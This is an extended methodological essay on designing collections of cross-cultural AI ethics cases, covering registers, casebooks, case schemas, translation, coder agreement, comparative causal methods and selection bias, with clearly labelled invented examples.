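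The journal *International Review of Information Ethics* published a special issue of AI ethics cases in 2024. In their *Introduction*, the editors Andes, Hegde and Rockwell (2024) argue that people who work with AI need practice in talking about ethics and that difficult cases provide it. They hoped the issue would be the first of a series. The issue's open licence lets a lecturer in Nairobi, for example, rewrite a Canadian case for Kenyan students and publish the new version. Comparing the two versions would show what the lecturer thought had to change.

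Teaching cases can focus on business strategy even when their subject raises many ethical questions. *Adalat AI* (Doherty, Siegelman and Hattendorf, 2026), a 15-page case from Stanford's business school, is one example. Students decide whether the founders should stay a non-profit close to the government, become a company that can raise capital, or spin off a commercial product. That choice could well affect whose interests the courts' software serves.

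### Registers and policy examples

Many governments now list the AI systems they use in public registers. In *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini (2026) mapped 27 registers, observatories and similar initiatives for a civil society network that UNESCO supports. They found that these collections concentrate on North America and Europe, and that public-sector AI in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Arab states is less systematically documented. Their own list also leans toward Europe, since at least 12 of the 27 initiatives are Spanish, including registers from Barcelona, Tarragona, Valencia and the Basque Country.

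The public body that uses a system normally writes its entry in a register. Registers have an advantage over contests because public bodies are supposed to list dull and unpopular systems as well as their successes. But the description of a welfare algorithm, for example, would then come from the welfare office rather than from someone whose benefits the office stopped. Nayyar and colleagues drew up a template that officials, campaigners and journalists can all fill in, and that also covers systems a government has abandoned.

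Other policy collections summarise the situation in a whole country. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *India AI Justice Atlas* lists Adalat AI among the tools in Indian courts and groups its information under tools, tasks, users, scope, training and regulation. It records that India has no law specifically on AI in courts, but that bodies such as the Kerala High Court have begun to issue guidelines restricting its use. Kerala made one AI system compulsory, but it also limits what judges may do with others, which is an example of local rules deciding where AI is acceptable. Someone who read only the success story would miss these limits.

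In 2020, Singapore's data protection authority and partners released two volumes in which organisations such as DBS Bank and the health technology company UCARE.AI explained how they had applied Singapore's framework for AI governance. The ASEAN guide of 2024 took its four parts from the same framework, and its annex has similar accounts, including one from the Indonesian company Gojek. The organisations describe what they did under each part, from internal oversight to communication with users.

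These accounts connect a shared framework to particular decisions more directly than India's casebooks do. A reader can compare how two companies decided whether a person should review a model's output. But each organisation describes its own compliance, and the framework's headings leave no obvious place to explain why customers in Jakarta and Singapore might have different ideas of fairness.

### Where a reader can see a principle change

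To see how people adapted a principle, a reader needs to know which principle they started from, what they did to apply it, why they understood it that way, and whether anyone affected disagreed. The table covers these four points for the most informative real cases above.

| Case | Principle | What people did | Reason recorded | Disagreement recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darsel | Consent | Obtained it from parents or schools | None | None |
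| Luma Learn | Privacy | Followed national rules on where to store data | Legal requirements | None |
| SocraticAI | Privacy | Showed lecturers only class-wide patterns | To avoid adversarial monitoring | None |
| Teacher scoring | Fairness | Adjusted scores for students' backgrounds | Fair comparison, in one report | Teachers' complaints and lawsuits |

Teacher scoring has the fullest record, but the dispute was between employers and employees, not between cultures. Luma Learn adapted to laws, and SocraticAI to a university classroom. Darsel may have adapted to different views about who can speak for a child, or schools may have been easier to reach than parents. None of the schemas described here has a field for how local people understand a principle, so readers usually can't check whether culture made the difference.

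The IndiaAI Mission probably holds better material than it has published. Applicants to the education casebook had to write separately about ethics, inclusion, obstacles and lessons, and the organisers received 271 submissions. Researchers with access to all of them could read the 36 selected cases in the applicants' own words, as well as the 235 that the organisers rejected.

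## How should a collection be built to show how principles are adapted?

A collection that documents adaptation needs a field for how local people understand a principle, which existing schemas lack. Its organisers also have to decide what counts as one case, where to look for cases, who writes and translates them, how to sort them, and who checks and revises them. Each decision involves trade-offs. International bioethics casebooks, which have existed for years, and recent research on using cases to guide AI systems offer some precedents.

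### Choosing the unit

The most useful entry covers one system in one setting over a stated period. The setting is the institution that runs the system and the people who use it, such as a district clinic and the families it serves. An entry about a whole country would have to average the views of people who disagree.

India's casebooks mostly organized cases by product, which hides differences between places. For example, Darsel's single entry covered several countries, so readers couldn't see where schools gave consent instead of parents. Three linked cases, all starting from the principle of consent, would have shown this.

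Studying each product in several places means covering fewer products. Organisers with the budget for 90 rounds of interviews can study 90 products in one place each, or 30 products in three places each. The second plan is better for documenting adaptation, because readers can see what happened to the same principle in different places.

### Finding cases

UNESCO's *Casebook on Human Dignity and Human Rights* (2011) contains 30 cases for teaching bioethics, all heard by a high court. Court cases are convenient because a judge has already established the facts, heard both sides and given reasons. But they come from places where patients can afford to sue. Twenty of the 30 come from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, according to a table that the Japan Society for Medical Education's translators added. One comes from Africa and none from Latin America. The working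 group behind the book had members from Israel, Russia and Morocco, so having an international committee doesn't ensure that the cases will come from a wide range of countries.

Bioethics teachers in the Asia-Pacific region have complained that standard teaching materials have a narrow geographic focus. Using examples from Hong Kong, Australia, Pakistan and Malaysia, they argue for cases with plenty of local context that still connect to general principles, so that students elsewhere can learn from them. They also ask what makes a case truly local. As a rough test for AI cases, an entry about a chatbot in Lahore doesn't show any adaptation if it would read just as well with the city changed to Leeds.

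The World Health Organization looked beyond the courts for its *Casebook on ethical issues in international health research* (2009), which has 64 cases drawn from real episodes in health research. Organisers of an AI collection could list systems, both current and abandoned, from public registers, clinics' purchasing records and local organisations, then pick some of each at random. This would take longer than inviting submissions, and some owners would refuse to take part. Publishing the number of refusals would help readers judge what is missing.

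### Generating variations on a few real cases

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a way to get more out of a small number of cases. Their cases are questions that someone might ask an AI system, and they want to record which kinds of answer people find appropriate. They tried the process on legal advice:

1. **Seed cases.** They collected 33 questions, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
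2. **Expert dimensions.** In six online workshops, 20 legal experts from the United States and the United Kingdom considered five kinds of answer, from a refusal to a detailed reply citing specific laws. They discussed which facts affected their choice. For the game company, these included where it operated, whether children played its games and whether its advertisers also collected data.
3. **Generated variations.** GPT-4 rewrote a seed case along one of these dimensions. In the three new versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collected no data, collected data but kept it to themselves, or collected data and shared it with the company.
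4. **Public judgment.** Crowd workers rate how appropriate each answer is, and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same question. They can also correct generated cases that make no sense.

The third step could be very useful for studying adaptation. Researchers could describe the shared phone to families and change only the daughter's age, or only the relative who reads her messages. The answers would show at what ages, and for which relatives, each family finds this acceptable. But a generated variation isn't evidence of a real event, so a collection should store variations separately from real cases. It should also record where the people who judged the variations live and the reasons they gave, since a rating from 1 to 5 leaves those reasons out.

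The second step is harder to carry over. Lawyers from London and New York would probably think to vary the daughter's age, but might not think to vary whether the grandmother is on the mother's or father's side, which could matter a great deal in some families. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that case law is mainly a Western practice, and recommend involving experts in other legal traditions.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, thinks the problem is the reliance on experts. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways, so whoever chooses the dimensions for comparing cases has already excluded many possible interpretations. Caputo would let the public choose principles, have a model generate applications of each one, and ask people whether each application represents the principle and why.

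This would give non-experts more influence, but the model would choose which applications people saw. Caputo himself describes such models as "majoritarian machines", because they tend to reproduce the most common views in their training data. It would be safer to ask people in each setting, including the teenagers, which details would change their minds, and then have a model write the variations.

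### Writing the case

Someone who lives in the setting and speaks its language should write the case, and be paid and credited for it. A local author will notice what a visitor would miss, but may also depend on the clinic for work or treatment. A co-author from elsewhere can ask questions that the local author may find awkward, but this adds a second salary.

Authors also need a common format. Andes and colleagues prepared a template and example cases so that the cases in their special issue would be consistent enough to teach from. But authors tend to look only for what a template covers. They could write a free-form account first and fill in the template afterwards, which would leave room for things the organisers hadn't thought of.

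The table below proposes a schema and fills it in for an **invented case**. The clinic, the people and all the numbers are fictional.

| Field | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|
| System and setting | A health chatbot that a rural clinic offered to 46 households, 40 of which used it, from January to June 2026 |
| Principle as first stated | "The service must protect every user's privacy", from a national guideline on health AI |
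| Local interpretation | Relatives may know about each other's illnesses and medicines, but not about a teenager's questions on sex. Outsiders may know nothing |
| Insiders' term | "House talk", with the phrase in the original language |
| Comparer's category | Privacy; changed interpretation |
| What people did | The clinic kept one health record per household. The chatbot deleted questions about sex when the screen locked |
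| Who decided | The clinic's manager, after a meeting with 14 heads of household and private interviews with 22 women and 11 teenagers |
| Reasons given | Manager: relatives remind older patients to take their medicine. Teenagers: they would stop asking questions if their parents could read them. A preacher: parents shouldn't go looking for faults |
| Alternatives rejected | A PIN for each person, because 9 of 20 older users forgot theirs in a trial. A fully open record, because most of the teenagers objected |
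| Dissent | Four fathers wanted to read everything. One grandmother didn't want her sons to know about her medicines |
| Law and resources | The law lets people over 15 get advice on contraception without a parent. 31 of the 40 households had only one phone. The clinic lent a second phone to ten of these, and seven went on sharing |
| Outcome | Teenagers' questions rose from 12 to 45 a month. One mother saw a question in a notification, so the clinic turned previews off |
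| Evidence | Meeting notes, interview recordings and the chatbot's logs. Nobody interviewed the six households that declined |

The first field on the principle should record its exact wording and source, because people can support the same words and want different things. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's consultation of Americans. Participants proposed that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and also that developers shouldn't train it on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The paper treats these proposals as conflicting, but someone who associates DEI with a particular kind of workplace programme might support both. Readers could learn this only if the collection recorded what people meant.

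A collection should also record each person's reason separately. The teenagers and the preacher both wanted the chatbot to hide questions about sex, but for different reasons. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, an idea close to Rawls's overlapping consensus. If the author had merged their reasons into "the community values privacy", a reader couldn't predict where the teenagers and the preacher might disagree.

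The resources field helps separate culture from poverty. Seven of the ten households that borrowed a second phone kept sharing, so a lack of phones probably wasn't their only reason. Ten households is a small sample, though, and people may treat a borrowed phone differently from one they own.

The dissent field is the easiest to leave out, because the clinic would look better without it. In this case the manager overrode the grandmother, and readers need to know that she objected to judge whether this was a legitimate adaptation or a violation. Entries should also link to similar cases and explain the relevant differences, which none of the schemas that Knight and colleagues reviewed did.

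### Insiders' terms and comparers' categories

Someone searching the collection for privacy cases would not find one filed only under "house talk". But replacing that phrase with "privacy" would lose part of what the residents meant by it. Anthropologists call insiders' terms *emic* and the categories used for comparison *etic*.

The linguist Kenneth Pike coined "emic" and "etic" in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". A phonetic description of English includes the puff of air after the *p* in "pin", which is missing in "spin". English speakers treat the two as the same sound, so the difference isn't phonemic in English, but it is in Hindi, where *pal* means "moment" and *phal*, with the puff of air, means "fruit". A linguist who recorded only the distinctions that matter in English would mix up Hindi words.

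An AI researcher could make a similar mistake. Suppose residents in the invented case think relatives who know about an illness must also help with it. "House talk" would then include a duty to care for the patient as well as a limit on who may know. A standard privacy category does not cover that duty, so an author who recorded only the category would miss it. If the author recorded only the residents' phrase, readers could not compare the case with others.

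The author should therefore first write down the insiders' term in its original language, with a quotation that shows how people use it. The comparer then assigns a category, signs it and notes where it fits badly. If several cases fit badly in the same way, the organisers should add a category. Insiders' terms can also become categories. For example, a comparer could use Te Hiku's idea of guardianship to sort cases from places where people don't know the idea.

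### Consent and control over publication

Feng and colleagues edited some of the posts they collected to make them anonymous. Editing works less well for cases from a clinic that serves 40 households, where neighbours would easily recognise a grandmother who hides her medicines from her sons. People should therefore have two chances to refuse to take part, once before the interview and again after they have read or heard the finished case in their own language. The interviewer should ask teenagers for their decision in private.

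A case collection could publish a summary of each case and let approved researchers read the transcripts. A court similarly gave different readers different amounts of detail in a UNESCO casebook case about a trainee doctor with HIV who may have exposed patients to infection. The hospitals could give the doctor's name to colleagues in the department, but letters to patients could describe them only as a doctor in the joint training programme.

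Under the CARE principles, an Indigenous people's own institutions would also have authority over publication and later uses, including whether companies may train AI on the cases. A council could use this authority to suppress criticism of itself. Organisers could agree that the council may block a case but not edit what anyone said in it. They could list the blocked case by number, so that readers would at least know it was missing.

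### Translating

The original-language text should remain the authoritative version, with the translation beside it. An English-only collection would be cheaper and easier to search, but readers could not check what the translators had changed.

The Japanese version of UNESCO's casebooks shows how a translator's choice of words can change an argument. One case is about a premature baby who survived an abortion and whom the doctor then left to die. The discussion mentions the view that a parent's life isn't equal to a newborn's. The translators used 人生, the life a person leads, for the parent, and 生命, life in the biological sense, for the baby. This makes the view easier to accept, because the two words imply that the parent and the baby have different kinds of life. The translators put the English word "life" in brackets after both, so readers can see that the original used the same word.

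Back-translation would probably have missed this, since a second translator would turn both words back into "life". It catches plain errors well, but it can't show that a word has picked up new associations. Translators' notes can help with that. In a passage on Kant in the same book, the supervising translator explains that "subject" means something people act upon, the opposite of Kant's usual sense. Each translated case also includes its translator's name, so readers know whom to ask.

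When authors quote an international principle, they should use the version that local people read, because an apparent local interpretation may come partly from the official translation. For example, Eubios Ethics Institute, which publishes bioethics teaching materials, offers UNESCO's declaration on bioethics in eight languages, including Thai, Indonesian and Vietnamese.

### Coding the cases

To count or compare cases, people have to sort them into categories, which researchers call coding. They also need to check whether two people who follow the same instructions sort the cases in the same way. Suppose two coders read 50 cases and decide whether each one shows an adaptation:

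| | Coder B: adaptation | Coder B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: adaptation | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: not | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 35 of the 50 cases, or 0.70, but they would agree on some cases even if they labeled them at random. Coder A says "adaptation" 60% of the time and coder B 50% of the time. Choosing at random at those rates, they would both say "adaptation" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of cases and "not" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50.

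Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On a widely used scale from 1977, scores from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", though the boundaries are arbitrary. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.65.

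A score of 0.40 is too low for the organisers to rely on one coder. At least one of the two coders found an adaptation in 35 cases, but both found one in only 20. A reported count of 30 adaptations would therefore depend heavily on who did the coding.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the cases belong in one category, as they might in a collection about adaptation. Suppose two coders both chose "adaptation" in 45 of 50 cases and disagreed on the other five, with one coder choosing "adaptation" in three of those and the other coder choosing it in two. They would agree 90% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance would be slightly above 90%, so kappa would be about −0.05. Organisers should therefore publish the full table of the coders' choices along with the score.

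### When coders from different cultures disagree

When kappa is low, researchers usually rewrite the instructions and retrain the coders. This is the right response if the instructions were vague or someone misread a case. But suppose that coder A comes from the district and coder B doesn't, and that many of their disagreements are about families who consent together. Coder A calls this an adaptation of consent, while coder B thinks nobody obtained consent, so there was nothing to adapt. Both have read the facts correctly but understand consent differently, and the collection is supposed to record that difference.

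Two coders aren't enough to show that people from different places interpret the cases differently, since the two may also differ in age, profession or patience. The organisers could recruit several coders from each place and compare agreement within and between the groups. If kappa were about 0.75 within each group and 0.40 between them, the groups would probably be interpreting the cases differently. If it were 0.40 everywhere, a problem with the instructions would be a more likely explanation. The coders should also write down their reasons before they talk to each other.

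When coders agree on the facts but disagree on the category, the collection should keep both codes. Many researchers instead ask coders to reach a consensus. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three people judge 40 customer requests, such as refund claims, and agree on a final answer to each. The written policy didn't directly decide 35 of these requests. Seeking consensus was reasonable there because the researchers needed a single human answer to compare with the models' decisions. In a collection about adaptation, requiring consensus would erase some of the most informative disagreements, possibly in favour of whoever argued most confidently.

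### Reviewing

In UNESCO's casebook, students read the facts, then several arguments for answering yes or no, and finally the court's ruling, which settles the question. A collection of AI cases can rarely rely on a court, so its organisers have to decide who can approve a case. Academic reviewers are good at noticing when the evidence doesn't support a claim, but they are less likely to know that the "heads of household" at a meeting were all men, or that everyone was afraid of the clinic's manager.

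At least one reviewer should come from the setting where the case took place, and people whom the case describes should be able to attach a signed objection. Reviewers should also keep descriptions of what people did separate from judgments about whether it was good practice. Anyone who recommends a practice should give their name and the standard they used. These steps slow publication, and some disputes will remain unresolved when a case comes out.

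Reviewers can use generated variations of a case to test whether a local interpretation is accurate. If an entry says that relatives may know about each other's medicines, reviewers could ask residents about a lodger, an uncle by marriage or medicine for depression. *Botender* (2025) describes software that generates cases in a similar way to show an online community where its members disagree about how their chatbot should behave. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), students in two university classes tried a related method, writing rules on the use of generative AI by discussing concrete cases. If residents find that they share a rule about "house talk" but apply it differently, the entry's author should correct it.

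### Updating

Cases in the UNESCO casebook refer only to the court of "that country", and the Japanese translators had to supply the countries and years. Leaving out these details may help students concentrate on the ethics, but it makes comparison risky. The cases run from 1914 to 2008, and a reader who compared an American ruling on consent from 1914 with an Indian one from 2008 might attribute to culture a difference caused by nearly a century of change in medicine and law.

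The World Health Organization handled old cases better. According to a review in *Books & Electronic Media*, several entries in its collection begin by warning readers of their age, for example by noting that the research took place in the 1970s. AI cases will need such warnings much sooner, because a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. Each entry should name the model and the dates, and the organisers should recheck it after a new model, a new law or a serious complaint. They should keep each old version, because a change from "the parents may read everything" to "the parents may read nothing" is evidence of adaptation.

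People change too, so a girl whose parents agreed to her interview when she was 14 should be able to withdraw it as an adult. The organisers need staff to handle such requests, so part of the budget has to go towards maintaining old cases instead of adding new ones.

### If AI systems learn from the cases

Developers might also want to use the collection to guide an AI system. If they simply tell a model to be fair, it has to infer what "fair" means from its training data. Caputo argues that decisions in particular cases would make such principles more specific. He wants the cases to come from many cultures, because opposite practices can serve the same value. For example, some people take off a head covering to pray and others put one on, and both may do it out of piety. A model trained on only one of these practices could easily misinterpret the other as disrespect.

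There are two main ways to use cases. One is to show a model relevant cases whenever it has to make a decision. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Chen and Zhang divide this into three steps: find past cases that may be relevant, select those that should count as precedents, and use them to decide the new case. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, precedents produced more accurate decisions than general rules in most of the communities Chen and Zhang studied. The other way is to train a model on the cases. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests, for instance, that a model trained on a ruling about discriminatory lending could learn to avoid similar discrimination. It also raises the question of who should be responsible for developing this "case law", which is harder to answer across cultures because people may not recognise the same authority.

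A collection that documents adaptation records what people did, whether or not they were right, so it isn't automatically a good guide. The Saudi service that texted guardians about women's movements would belong in it, and a model could wrongly treat the entry as a recommendation.

The experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how easily this might happen. They gave models a written policy, a borderline request and three similar past cases, and changed one part of those cases at a time. Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. When the researchers warned the model that past decisions might be wrong, the effect fell to about 22 points. Some smaller Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded decisions, but the largest ones didn't.

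The past cases influenced the models even with the decisions removed. Approval rates for all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points lower when the past cases were strong claims than when they were weak ones. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the request every time when it appeared beside weaker complaints, and never when it appeared beside complaints from guests who had no hot water or no running water.

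These were customer service decisions, so the effects may differ for ethical questions. But a collection full of grave cases, such as police seizing health records, could make a mother reading her daughter's messages look trivial. Developers could test for this before relying on the collection by showing a model the daughter's complaint beside mild cases and then beside grave ones, with and without the recorded decisions, and checking whether its answer changes.

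## What can comparing cases from different cultures prove?

A reader of the invented case about the clinic that kept one health record per household could conclude that the clinic adapted the principle of privacy, that the local culture led it to do so, and that other clinics with similar patients should do the same. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and a collection that firmly establishes the first may offer almost no evidence for the other two.

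### Three claims

To show that an adaptation occurred, an author needs to record the principle's wording, what the staff did, and what they would otherwise have done. For example, a clinic that keeps household records may not have adapted anything if its supplier sold only software that keeps records that way.

To show that culture caused the adaptation, researchers need evidence of what the clinic would have done if its patients had held different views and everything else had been the same. Nobody can observe that directly, so they have to compare the clinic with others or reconstruct how its staff made the decision.

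To show that the adaptation was good, researchers need facts about its effects and a moral standard to judge them by. Suppose more grandmothers took their medicines after the change and fewer daughters asked about contraception. Someone who puts health first and someone who puts autonomy first could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether to keep the household record. Proving that culture caused the practice wouldn't settle their disagreement, because people can have cultural reasons for bad practices as well as good ones.

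### Comparing a few places

In 1843, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill described two methods that researchers still use to compare cases. One, the method of difference, compares places that are alike in everything except the suspected cause. For example, two clinics in one city might run the same chatbot under the same law for patients with similar incomes, but serve communities with different ideas about family privacy. If only one clinic adopts a household record, those different ideas are a plausible reason. But no two places are alike in everything else, and the clinics might have made different choices because their managers had different preferences.

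In the method of agreement, researchers compare places that differ in almost everything but had the same result. For example, a Ghanaian radio station and a Norwegian fishing museum might both refuse to sell their recordings to AI companies, as Te Hiku did. If all three had lost something valuable to outsiders before, that history might explain the refusals better than the Māori idea of guardianship, which only Te Hiku has. However, the same result can have different causes. The museum may have refused because it thought the price was too low, and guardianship could still be Te Hiku's reason.

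Advice on choosing pairs of cases is usually written for researchers who can pick from a known list. In *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, Gisselquist considers what to do when there is no such list and it takes substantial research just to find out whether a case has the feature of interest. AI researchers usually face both problems. Nobody has a full list of health chatbots, and it could take months to learn how families in one district understand privacy.

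### Reconstructing one decision

Researchers can also look for evidence of the cause within a single case, a method called process tracing. If patients' views led the clinic to adopt the household record, the clinic's manager must have learned about those views before ordering the software. Finding that the manager ordered it first would nearly rule out the cultural explanation. The opposite order would only weakly support it, because many other explanations fit the same dates.

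Rarer evidence can support an explanation much more strongly. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that patients' views drove the decision. If they did, there is a 30% chance that the minutes record the manager turning down a cheaper option for that reason. If they didn't, the chance is 3%. Finding such a note raises the probability from 50% to about 91% (0.30 ÷ 0.33). Not finding it lowers the probability only to about 42% (0.70 ÷ 1.67), because most managers wouldn't write that reason down even if it were the real one.

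These figures depend on how often people give cultural reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. If 20% of managers would do so, perhaps because "our patients prefer it" sounds better than "it was less work", the same note raises the probability only to 60%.

### Causes that work in combination

The American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987 for studies with too many cases to hold in mind and too few for ordinary statistics. Researchers decide whether each condition is present in each case, list the combinations in a "truth table", and look for the combinations that always occur with the result being studied.

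The table below covers 24 **invented** clinics that installed the same chatbot. The result of interest is whether the clinic chose a household record.

| Most patients see health information as the household's | Most families share a phone | Law gives parents access to children's records | Clinics | Chose a household record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 | 5 |
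| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 4 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 0 | Unknown |
| No | No | No | 3 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in the law, and all nine clinics in them chose a household record. The law therefore made no difference where patients held the household view and shared phones, and the researcher can drop it from that combination. Every clinic with the parental access law also chose a household record. The simplest summary is:

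household record = parental access law, OR (household view AND shared phones)

Culture mattered in these clinics only in combination with shared phones. Where patients held the household view but had their own phones, no clinic chose a household record unless it was under legal pressure to do so. *QCA for field research* (2025) describes a condition like this as not enough to produce a result by itself, but a necessary part of a combination that is enough, though other combinations can produce the same result. A researcher who asked only whether culture or poverty explained the records would have missed this combination.

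The summary also assumes that a clinic with the law but neither of the other conditions would have chosen a household record. This is a guess, because there was no such clinic among the cases. If it is wrong, the law is sufficient only in combination with the household view or shared phones. Researchers should report which guess they made.

Real cases seldom fit so neatly. *An Introduction to Crisp Set QCA* (Grofman and Schneider, 2009) explains two measures of how well a combination fits the cases. Consistency is the share of cases with the combination that had the result. If one of the nine clinics with the household view and shared phones had kept separate records, consistency would be 0.89 instead of 1. Coverage is the share of cases with the result that the combination accounts for. With all nine clinics having the result, coverage is 9 of 14, or 64%.

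The number of rows doubles with each condition, so ten conditions would produce 1,024 rows for 24 clinics. Nearly every clinic would then have its own row, and the method would find a neat formula even if the clinics had decided at random. The results also depend on the cut-offs, since a clinic where 51% of patients hold the household view counts as a "yes" and one with 49% as a "no". Ragin tells researchers to go back to the cases and check whether each combination makes sense there, which in practice means more process tracing.

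### Wealth and law

Rich countries tend to have more phones per person, better-funded regulators and, in surveys, more individualist values. If German clinics kept a separate record for each patient and Kenyan clinics kept one for each household, any of these differences could be the reason. Comparing communities within one country removes many of the differences in law and some in infrastructure.

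In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that those with more trade and money had more stories featuring trust and universalist moral values. Geography could have explained part of the pattern, so he also made a similar comparison of neighbouring societies. He describes the evidence that markets caused the difference as tentative.

If markets change people's values, income can affect both the local culture and a clinic's choice of software, so researchers should adjust for it. But if people who trust strangers also trade more and grow richer, adjusting for income removes part of the cultural effect the researchers want to measure. They can't determine which is right from statistics alone, so they have to state in advance what they think causes what. They have to do the same for law, which may express local values or, like much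 of South Africa's data protection law, follow a foreign model.

A pattern across countries may also fail to hold for the people in them. Assuming that it does hold is called the ecological fallacy, and *What Can Cross-cultural Correlations Teach Us About Human Nature?* cautions against it. In 1950, the sociologist William Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. They had settled in states where literacy was already high. Likewise, household records could be common in countries with strong family values even if the families with the strongest values disliked such records.

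### Countries that copy each other

In 1889, the English scientist Francis Galton responded to a study that had compared marriage customs across hundreds of societies. He asked how many of the customs were independent, since several tribes might have taken theirs from one source. Researchers now call this Galton's problem. It is a serious problem when comparing AI rules, because governments openly borrow them. If companies across Southeast Asia organise human oversight in the same way, they may all be following the ASEAN guide.

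A standard formula shows how much information such copying can cost:

effective number of cases = number of cases ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × similarity)

Similarity here is the share of total variation that lies between groups of countries rather than within them. If 30 countries fall into three groups of ten and the similarity is 0.5, the effective number of countries is 30 ÷ 5.5, so an average estimated from all 30 is about as precise as one estimated from five or six independent countries.

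Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, tested how often similarities between nearby nations mislead researchers. They simulated two traits across 236 nations. Neither trait affected the other, but nearby nations were made to resemble one another. A sound method should produce a false link between the traits about 5% of the time. When the resemblance was strong, ordinary regression produced one up to 77% of the time. Comparing countries only with others on the same continent, a common remedy, still produced one 35% of the time.

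The researchers then reanalysed 12 published correlations between national characteristics. When they controlled for geographic distance and related languages, half of the correlations were compatible with no association. Among 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, only 8% had tried to account for such connections between nations.

Researchers disagree about how to fix this problem. The statistician Gelman (2018) suggests adding the groups to the model, or analysing differences within and between groups separately, though he doubts that this solves the whole problem. Claessens and colleagues think it isn't enough, because countries within a group still resemble each other. They prefer models in which the expected similarity between any two countries depends on how far apart they are and how closely their languages are related. In their simulations, these models removed the false findings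 that came from shared linguistic ancestry, but still gave wrong results about 23% of the time when neighbouring countries strongly resembled each other.

*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns against applying any such control by default, because it can add bias as well as remove it, and recommends starting from a causal model. *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, a response from the researchers who ran the simulations, maintains that the usual controls performed badly whether or not anyone has found a better one.

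A collection of a few dozen AI cases is too small for most of these models, but its organisers can more simply record where each rule came from. If ten clinics keep household records because they follow one ministry's template, that would then count as one decision. If two of the ten changed the template, those changes are worth studying closely, because the template shows exactly what the staff started from.

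### Collections of successes

Showcases like India's casebooks choose entries partly for their impact. In an invented example, developers have installed 200 health chatbots and adapted 150 of them to local ideas of privacy. A chatbot counts as a success if most patients still use it after a year.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
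| Not adapted | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |

Adapted and unadapted chatbots succeeded equally often, and 75% of all the chatbots were adapted. A collection of all 80 successes would therefore contain 60 adapted chatbots, also 75%, and a reader could easily conclude from this that adaptation helps.

Without the failures, nobody can tell what the success rates were, because the same 80 entries are consistent with very different rates. If developers had adapted only 100 of the 200 chatbots, the success rates would have been 60% with adaptation and 20% without it. If they had adapted 160, the rates would have been 37.5% and 50%, and adaptation would have looked harmful.

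Political scientists have made the mistake of choosing which countries to study by their outcomes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes re-examined three well-known arguments using cases chosen without regard to outcome, and each time reached a different conclusion from the original. One argument was that repressing trade unions helped economies grow. This seemed plausible to people who looked mainly at fast-growing countries such as South Korea and Taiwan, but Geddes found little sign of it among developing countries in general.

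Research on AI policy can have a similar bias. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) compares how the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China manage AI risks. It covers areas selected partly because governments had publicly documented interventions there. That makes sense for describing the interventions, but the comparison can't show why governments intervene in some areas and not others.

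The successes can still show that adaptation wasn't necessary for success, because 20 of the 80 successful chatbots weren't adapted. If all 80 had been adapted, that would have been some evidence that adaptation was necessary. Even then, adaptation might not have explained why they succeeded, just as electricity doesn't explain it, although all 80 needed electricity.

Including the failures removes the selection bias, but not every other bias. For example, developers may adapt chatbots mainly in places where success is hard. The next table has the same totals as the first.

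| | Adapted | Not adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult places | 36 of 120 succeeded (30%) | 2 of 20 succeeded (10%) |
| Easy places | 24 of 30 succeeded (80%) | 18 of 30 succeeded (60%) |
| All places | 60 of 150 succeeded (40%) | 20 of 50 succeeded (40%) |

In both easier and more difficult settings, adapted chatbots succeed 20 percentage points more often than unadapted ones. The overall success rates are equal only because developers adapted chatbots mostly in settings where chatbots usually fail. The organisers would therefore need to record each setting's difficulty, preferably before anyone knew the result.

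Organisers who can't study all 200 could pick some at random, but Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case selection techniques in case study research*, warn against doing this with very few cases. Nearly one in four random samples of five from these 200 would contain no unadapted chatbot. Organisers with a budget for only five cases would do better to choose them deliberately, for instance by including both successes and failures from adapted and unadapted chatbots. They could then learn how adaptation worked in those cases, but could not estimate success rates from them.

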